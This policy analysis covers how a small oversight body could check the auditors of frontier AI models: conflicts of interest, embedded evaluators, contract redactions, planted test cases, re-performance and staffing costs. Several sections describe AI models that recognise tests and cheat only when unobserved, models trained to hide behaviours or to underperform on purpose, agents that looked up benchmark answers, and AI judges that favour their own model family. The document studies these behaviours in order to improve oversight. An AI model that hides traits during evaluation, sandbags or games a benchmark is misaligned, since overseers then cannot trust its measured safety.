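The standard also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and its checklist asks whether staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. During METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, but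 an official who read only the checklist answer would have missed them. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, no other significant business with the developer, and protection from retaliation.

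Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. That seems to conflict with the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

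OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on their announcements and OpenAI's.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models |
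| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,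 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The pilots are still an advance because the assessors will see unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely see. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois auditors will have to check that from 2028.

### Contracts and redactions

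The developer's contract with an evaluator also determines how much of the evaluation others can read. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text. In June, however, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

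Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publicly disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

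An oversight body that read only the published reports would therefore see some conclusions without the evidence behind them, as Illinois officials will when they read redacted audits. The evaluator might not be free to hand over the missing evidence unless a law overrode the contract.

The prospect of losing access can also influence what an evaluator writes. METR and Redwood edited their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, and said that apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector could compare the drafts, but could not easily tell which criticisms a cautious evaluator had never written down.

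Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. The European Union is considering rules that would give it access without relying on these contracts. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft rules would let the European Commission use a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The rules cover the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models, but a body that checks evaluators would need similar powers to repeat their most demanding tests.

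### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them what is missing from the files. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

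The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni also believes communication with outside evaluators was the reason, and said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to them. thezvi notes that all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation.

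Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without the records of its investigation. Both could be partly true, since an employee might break a rule about information while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, other employees now have a reason to wait for permission before answering an evaluator's questions. Boeing's limits on when its unit members could contact the FAA created a similar problem. A later inspector would find this hesitation hard to detect, because the file would have no record of conversations that didn't happen.

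### When two good evaluators disagree

An oversight body that repeats an evaluation may get a different answer even if the first evaluator did nothing wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR read the report and some non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. That was a criticism of the argument rather than a finding that the risk was high. An inspector could not resolve such a disagreement by repeating a test and would have to judge the reasoning.

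Measurements also depend on judgment. METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks depended heavily on its choices in handling the data. A second evaluator could make different, equally defensible choices.

Even a simple score can mean two things. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In Marlow's test, Tern's model got 62 of 200 questions right, which is exactly 31% on those questions. If they were a random sample of all the questions Marlow might have asked, the model's accuracy on that population could plausibly be about 25% to 37%. A second evaluator with 200 new questions might get 50 or 75 right answers from the same model without either evaluator having made a mistake.

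Shared standards would limit this kind of disagreement, but Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that consistent standards for valid and reproducible benchmark results are still at an early stage. Until they mature, an auditor accused of poor work can often reply that it used a different but reasonable method.

### A small community

An oversight body that wanted a second opinion would have few people to ask. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of these evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people they evaluate, and CAISI recruits from the same circles.

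Bak-Coleman gives several examples of ties between evaluators and AI companies. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then received credit on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

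A former colleague of the first evaluator may hesitate to criticise the work, though none of these ties shows that a finding was wrong. The restrictions developers want could leave an oversight body with even fewer people to ask for a re-check. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

### Models that recognise a test

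A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. This is called test awareness or evaluation awareness, and repeating the test does not correct for it.

Anthropic looked for unstated suspicions in its Claude models and, according to Live in the Future (2026), found them on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of tests of destructive code-writing, but in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part.

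Newer models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure does not measure how often this changed the model's behaviour. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, the test might still predict how it behaves there. Anthropic's figures suggest that its models are much less suspicious in ordinary use, but those figures come from earlier work with a different method.

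Suppose a model suspects it is being tested on 96% of test tasks and never cheats when it does. On the other 4%, and in all real use, it cheats 5% of the time. In 1,000 test tasks it would cheat about twice, so an auditor would report a rate of 0.2%, when the rate in real use is 25 times higher. An oversight body that repeated the test perfectly would also find about 0.2%, and the agreement would make everyone more confident in the wrong rate.

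Seth and Sankarapu explain that better behavioural testing cannot fully solve this, because a model that hides a trait during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They still consider behavioural tests adequate for many narrower questions, such as whether a model shows demographic bias.

An inspector could instead examine the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the detectors would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. They also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which most outside evaluators do not have.

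Another approach is to study what the model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion by OpenAI's models when the company uses them internally. A second team could re-read the records of that use without giving the model another chance to recognise a test. But the records contain the company's own work, so OpenAI may be especially reluctant to share them.

### What is easier to repeat in AI

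In some ways, AI evaluations are easier to re-check than audits in older industries. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could never measure the same smoke twice, but a developer that keeps a model's files can restore the exact version an auditor tested. Software can also record every prompt, setting and answer as the test runs, whereas an accountant who interviews a manager usually has only notes.

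Many tests are also cheap to rerun. An inspector with the right access could run Marlow's 200 questions on Tern's model ten times to see how much the score varied, then compare results with the safeguards on and off. That would quickly reveal Marlow's mistake. A test in which an AI agent works on a task for days costs much more to rerun, and someone has to judge the whole sequence of actions rather than a single answer.

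Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, for collecting evidence automatically throughout a system's life. A model update can trigger a new round of tests, and the software compares the results with set requirements. This would help with conclusions that go out of date, but only for requirements that somebody has turned into measurements. Automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with answers that a program can verify. They are less useful where people have to judge the result or take part in the test.

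Encryption can let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, the research institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini this way. After both sides approved the test code, AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights went into a secure enclave (a sealed computing environment) at Google. Google could not read the questions, and AVERI could not copy the weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so outsiders have no result to compare with a second test. But an oversight body could use the same method to rerun an auditor's secret questions, if Google had kept that version of the model and agreed to give the body access.

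## What can an oversight body with few staff do to catch more?

A small oversight body can hand off much of its work. Developers can pay for the checks, a second evaluator can repeat a test, and software can scan the logs. This saves staff time, but the body still needs a few good experts to choose the second evaluator and catch what the software misses.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues compare developers that choose their own evaluators with the banks that chose their own credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, so agencies that wanted the business had a reason to be generous. As a result, they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

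Their alternative is a compulsory fund. Companies that need an assessment pay into it, and a fund administrator chooses and pays a licensed evaluator (IVO) for each job. The administrator is part of the oversight body but is governed separately, and developers and IVOs have no role in governing it. To bid, an IVO submits a plan of its tests and the access they require. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition. The developer can object to an IVO for a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick the replacement. The administrator pays the IVO for reaching milestones, such as handing over its evidence, regardless of what the IVO finds.

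Random assignment was part of the successful reform in Gujarat, where any certified team could sample chimney smoke. It is harder for frontier models, because an assessment may need a biologist who understands pathogens, and the developer will not want to give unfamiliar evaluators access to its weights. If there are ten licensed IVOs, perhaps four have the right biologists and two of those recently worked for the developer, which leaves two to choose from. Drawing lots between them would still be better than letting a committee pick, since it takes almost no time and lobbying cannot affect the result. Rotation is weaker, because a developer could work out whose turn comes next and time its release to get the IVO it prefers.

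The security objection is serious, but it can be reduced. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body, or a contractor, check each IVO's staff and computer security. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators who work inside a developer can have deeper access under stronger security controls. An evaluator who uses the developer's machines can take less information away, so the choice of evaluator matters less for security. But Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will work on the developer's terms. A developer could also cite security to veto an IVO, since outsiders can hardly test the claim. The oversight body could require the developer to put any objection in writing within a week and then accept the next qualified IVO in the draw.

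Running the scheme takes a modest amount of staff time. If 12 assessments a year receive three bids each, and each bid takes three person-days to read, reading them all takes 108 person-days, or about half of one employee's working year.

There are few studies of payment models, so Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but endorse none of them. A common fund also creates a new dependence, because an IVO with no other large customer may write whatever plan the committee seems to like. An oversight body that has picked an IVO may also be slow to admit that the IVO did poor work. Separate governance should help, but less so in a body of ten people, where the two teams would work side by side.

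### Deciding which audits to re-check

Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to check a mix of random assessments, high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. Each check ends with a written decision that the work is acceptable, needs specified corrections or is materially deficient. An IVO that can't support its conclusions has to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated faults can't receive new work while the body reviews its licence. A long gap between finding bad work and acting on it let BF Borgers keep growing, and a pause like this would avoid that gap.

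The body should report its random and targeted checks separately. Suppose it re-checks ten of 40 audits, four at random and six because of complaints or high stakes. It finds three bad audits among the six and none among the four. The combined rate of 30% is not a sound estimate for all 40 audits, because the body didn't choose the six at random. The four random checks are better evidence about the audits it didn't target, but four is a very small sample.

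Secrecy is harder for a small body, as KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists suggests. The simplest solution is to choose which files to inspect only after the auditors have closed them. Auditors could close their files on a fixed date and send the oversight body a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. The body would draw lots the next day, so even its own inspectors could not know the selection in advance.

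Choosing audits by draw adds almost no work to file inspections. For re-performance, developers would have to keep every audited model and its test settings available until after the draw, because any of them might be chosen. High-stakes checks would also remain easy to predict.

### Planting cases with known answers

Planted faults, which Rahman's contract uses to catch monitors who don't check, can also measure an evaluator's skill. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, with some hidden among an evaluator's ordinary work.

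Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models that could serve as examples. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and was trained not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts.

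The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one or a human team might do better, but missing one planted behaviour is still weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful evaluator finds 60% of such behaviours and a careless one finds 20%. The careless evaluator is only twice as likely to miss one (80% against 40%), but eight times as likely to miss three in a row (51% against 6%). An oversight body should therefore wait for repeated misses before punishing anyone, or plant simpler faults, such as leaving a model's safeguards on. Any careful evaluator should notice that fault, which was the mistake in Marlow's test of Tern.

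Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviours their models had learned from written descriptions were easier to detect than those learned from examples of the behaviour itself. A body that planted only the easier kind would overestimate evaluators' skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a rough idea of the time involved. In one exercise, analysts had 40 person-hours, a week's work for one person, to examine five models, two of which another team had trained to underperform on purpose. Preparing and disguising the cases would take longer. Because the *AuditBench* models are public, an evaluator might recognise them, so an oversight body would need to build its own and keep them secret. It would also need a developer's help to pass them off as real.

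### Hiring a second evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the common fund to pay other IVOs to repeat tests, investigate incidents and settle disputed findings. They think the oversight body should not run evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. Neither the developers who paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the other IVOs' work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a similar power to make a financial firm pay for a review by an independent "skilled person".

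Re-performing an assessment in 200 person-days would cost about $320,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per employee. The oversight body might spend 40 person-days of its own writing the brief, arranging access and judging any disagreement. It could supervise five re-performances in the 200 person-days it would need to carry out one itself.

The second evaluator may also be too lenient or too harsh. Two firms that expect to review each other could agree to go easy, while a competitor might exaggerate faults to win the first firm's work. The body can reduce both risks by choosing the second evaluator at random and withholding the first result until the second is final. The body also needs someone who can tell a real fault from a reasonable difference in method.

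Banning the oversight body from all testing seems too strict. A spot check like the 40 questions for Tern's model would take little time and would not put the body in competition with evaluators for fees. It would also make the body less dependent on evaluators' accounts of each other.

### Seeing the full report

In the system Kalkar and colleagues propose, the oversight body receives every full report, including the confidential evidence. The public gets a standard statement of what the IVO tested, what it concluded and what limits apply. Illinois officials, by contrast, will get only redacted copies.

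If an expert needed ten days to read each full report, 12 reports would take 120 person-days. That is little work for learning which evaluators write vague conclusions or skip difficult tests. But the body would then hold details of the weaknesses in every leading model, which would make it attractive to spies. Reading the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises would be safer, though inspectors would find it harder to recheck details later.

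Developers may still withhold evidence from the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refuses without good reason, as standards for financial audits allow. Either rule gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence without the oversight body having to pursue it.

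### Publishing results and listening to insiders

Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website showing each developer's safety policies, its lead auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions. The oversight body could add the results of its own inspections of each auditor, identified by name. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sharing trends in evaluators' performance without naming them, which protects evaluators from unfair criticism but doesn't help customers avoid bad evaluators.

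Publishing inspection results deters poor work only if somebody acts on them, and some of BF Borgers's clients did not. The results would be harder to ignore under a common fund, where Kalkar and colleagues want them to influence which IVOs get future work. The oversight body should let an auditor publish a reply, since some of the body's criticisms will be wrong.

Outsiders could start checking auditors before any law passes. Brundage and colleagues ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter. These studies would need no staff from the oversight body, but researchers who depend on AI companies for money would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they study.

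Employees may know about problems that auditors never see. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and cash rewards for those who reveal that a developer has withheld or faked evidence. The oversight body could pay the rewards out of fines. But many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be reporting, and might lose more on those shares than a small office could offer.

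A reporting channel also needs someone to answer it, as the failures of New York's helpline showed. If an AI oversight body received 60 tips a year and spent two days on each, it would need 120 person-days. Some of that time would go to tips based on grudges or misunderstandings. Honest mistakes like Marlow's would produce no tips.

### Finding the money and the people

Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and listed companies fund most of the PCAOB's budget. A levy on AI developers could work the same way. Ten employees at IFP's rate would cost $3.5 million a year. Twelve assessments and three re-performances, at 200 person-days each, would add about $4.8 million. If six developers split the total equally, each would pay about $1.4 million before computing costs, which is less than 0.03% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5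 billion.

The amount is small, but a levy leaves the body dependent on whoever sets the levy, as the PCAOB depends on the SEC. A voluntary fund protects independence even less. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. They want companies to pay into an AI fund in advance and the fund to keep a reserve, so that a developer cannot stop an assessment by withholding money.

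A levy could also fund higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues would put the oversight body outside government partly so that it can pay more than the civil service. Raising the full cost per employee from $350,000 to $500,000 would add $1.5 million a year for a staff of ten. Higher pay would help the body hire specialists and perhaps keep them for longer than a short tour of duty. An inspector could still want a job at a developer that also offers shares.

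Countries could pool their experts, as the EU does when joint teams assess certifiers of medical devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight body's board, but they note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the evidence. Sharing planted cases and inspection methods would be an easier first step and would still save each country from building its own.

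The body can also limit how many auditors it supervises. Suppose a new auditor takes 60 person-days in its first year and 25 in each later year. A body with 330 days a year for this work could admit five auditors in its first year, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. It would then have to stop at 11 unless it hired more staff or an auditor left.

A cap on licences keeps the body from approving firms it has no time to watch, but it would also protect existing firms from competition and can cause a shortage like the one that followed the EU's stricter rules for certifiers. If the legislature requires 12 assessments a year and five auditors can manage only eight, the legislature should delay some deadlines or pay for more supervisors. Otherwise, the oversight body will face pressure to lower its standards. Licences for particular kinds of work, which Kalkar and colleagues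 favour, might help, because the body could approve a specialist cybersecurity firm without judging whether the firm could test for biological risks.

### What AI tools can screen

AI tools can read far more test records than a small staff can, and some faults are visible only in those records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs, or visited the website that hosted the test's dataset. A table of scores would have shown these runs as successes.

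*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that came with an official benchmark and had real test questions in its worked examples. The researchers found this through automated analysis, but only after they had finished evaluating the agent. An oversight body could run the same kind of analysis on every audit file it received.

Simple searches may be the most useful. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work on a scanner that looks for refusals. If Marlow had kept the model's answers, an inspector could have used such a scanner to find that many of the 138 "wrong" ones were refusals.

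AI tools can also look for mistakes in the test itself. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models working together found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in part of one benchmark. They also flagged likely errors that human reviewers had missed. But they missed one in six of the known problems, so a test may still have errors even if the models find none.

The tools are less reliable when they judge whether an answer is good, particularly if they resemble the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Models that judged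 other models tended to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

Other studies find that AI judges favour models related or similar to themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges gave their largest advantage to models from their own family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores for other models and how similar their behaviour was to the judge's. Some of the higher scores could be deserved, because a strong judge may resemble other strong models, but the paper still found the link after allowing for accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that tried to separate real quality from favouritism.

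In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of AI judges' preference for their own work. Detailed scoring rules do not eliminate the preference either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

An oversight body should avoid reviewing a model with a tool built on a model from the same family. But if it audits an OpenAI model, it can't simply send the confidential logs to a rival such as Anthropic. It could run an open model on its own computers, but it might be weaker than the model under review. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves because they mark some correct answers as wrong.

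Staff also need to measure what a tool misses. Suppose it passes 10,000 transcripts as clean, and an inspector reads a random 200 of them and finds no faults. The body can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the 10,000 contain a fault, which could still be nearly 150 transcripts. Reading the sample takes about 17 hours at five minutes per transcript. The inspector might miss the same kinds of fault as the tool, so a specialist in the risk being tested should read at least some of the sample.

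### An auditor of auditors, or something else?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write auditing standards for the government's final approval, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to reduce the risk of capture. Brundage and colleagues cite FINRA, which oversees securities brokers, and NERC, which sets standards for the electricity grid, as other private US bodies with public authority.

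Private auditors would do most of the work, so this body could be fairly small. It could also act faster and pay better than a government department. But it would take time to set up and need new laws. It would still rely on auditors to find the most serious dangers first, and their mistakes could do more harm than errors in a company's accounts.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies test for the most serious risks themselves, especially where testers need access to a model's internals or to information that affects national security. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's governance and security, and run standard benchmarks. Direct testing avoids relying on private evaluators' findings about the worst risks, but it takes far more staff.

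Stein and colleagues suggest that a large country might need hundreds of people. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Regulating AI like medical devices would need 100–200 people, and regulating it like aviation would need 600–900. They call these rough first estimates, and their staff counts may leave out bodies like the PCAOB, which has more than 500 inspectors, because their table gives fewer than 30 staff for accounting.

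The two proposals are compatible. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could test for biological and cyber risks, and a separate body with ten staff could check the private auditors who do everything else. That body could also compare the government's results with a private evaluator's. It should not be part of the institute whose results it compares, because it would then have a reason to favour that institute.

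Another approach would rely on courts and insurers. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would want to know about dangers early, and their insurers would want accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural customers for auditors because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Insurers could drop auditors that kept missing faults, and the government would need few inspectors.

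Relying on insurers works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and easy to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines frontier AI, argues that insurers can regulate only as far as the law makes someone pay for harm, so they struggle with rare disasters, small harms to many people, and cases where nobody can show who caused what. Governments have often had to step in for catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies, and think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the much less certain risks of developing frontier models.

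Insurers might therefore do much of the checking of ordinary business systems, so that a small public body could concentrate on frontier systems. Auditors could also be held liable. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors from lawsuits only if they followed established good practice, and warn against a gap where neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay.

### An illustrative plan for ten staff

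This illustrative plan assumes six developers, 12 assessments a year, ten licensed auditors and 220 working days per employee. The levy pays for the assessments and second evaluators.

| Task | Staff | What the time would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Assign auditors and run the fund | 1 | 36 bids at three days each, plus contracts and payments |
| License and supervise auditors | 1.5 | Ten existing auditors and one new one |
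| Read reports and inspect files | 2 | 12 full reports at ten days each; eight files at 40 days each |
| Repeat tests | 1 | Three re-performances by second evaluators at 40 days each; five in-house spot checks at 20 days each |
| Plant cases | 0.5 | Five cases at 22 days each |
| Run AI tools | 1 | Screen the logs of all 12 assessments and check samples by hand |
| Handle tips and sanctions | 1 | 60 tips at two days each; two disputed sanctions at 50 days each |
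| Manage, publish and protect information | 1 | Public reports, security and work with other countries |
| Reserve | 1 | Busy periods, departures and serious incidents |

Most of the ten staff would do several of these jobs, since the body needs at least two specialists in each of the four main risk fields. Forty days per inspection is a third of the rough PCAOB figure, so inspectors would have to rely on AI tools for much of the reading.

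Suppose one of the 12 assessments is bad. An inspector who opens the file has a 30% chance of recognising the fault, a spot check 60% and a full re-performance 80%. If the body chooses each set of checks at random and the checks' blind spots do not overlap, it has about a 52% chance of catching the bad assessment. Overlap would lower that figure, while good tips or AI screening could raise it.

If all ten staff did nothing but repeat assessments, they could cover 11 of the 12 and raise the chance to about 73%. But nobody would be free to license auditors, answer whistleblowers or defend a sanction on appeal. Extra money would be better spent on doubling the number of outside re-performances from three to six. That would raise the chance to about 64%, for roughly $950,000 and a little over half of the reserve employee's time, if enough independent evaluators were available.
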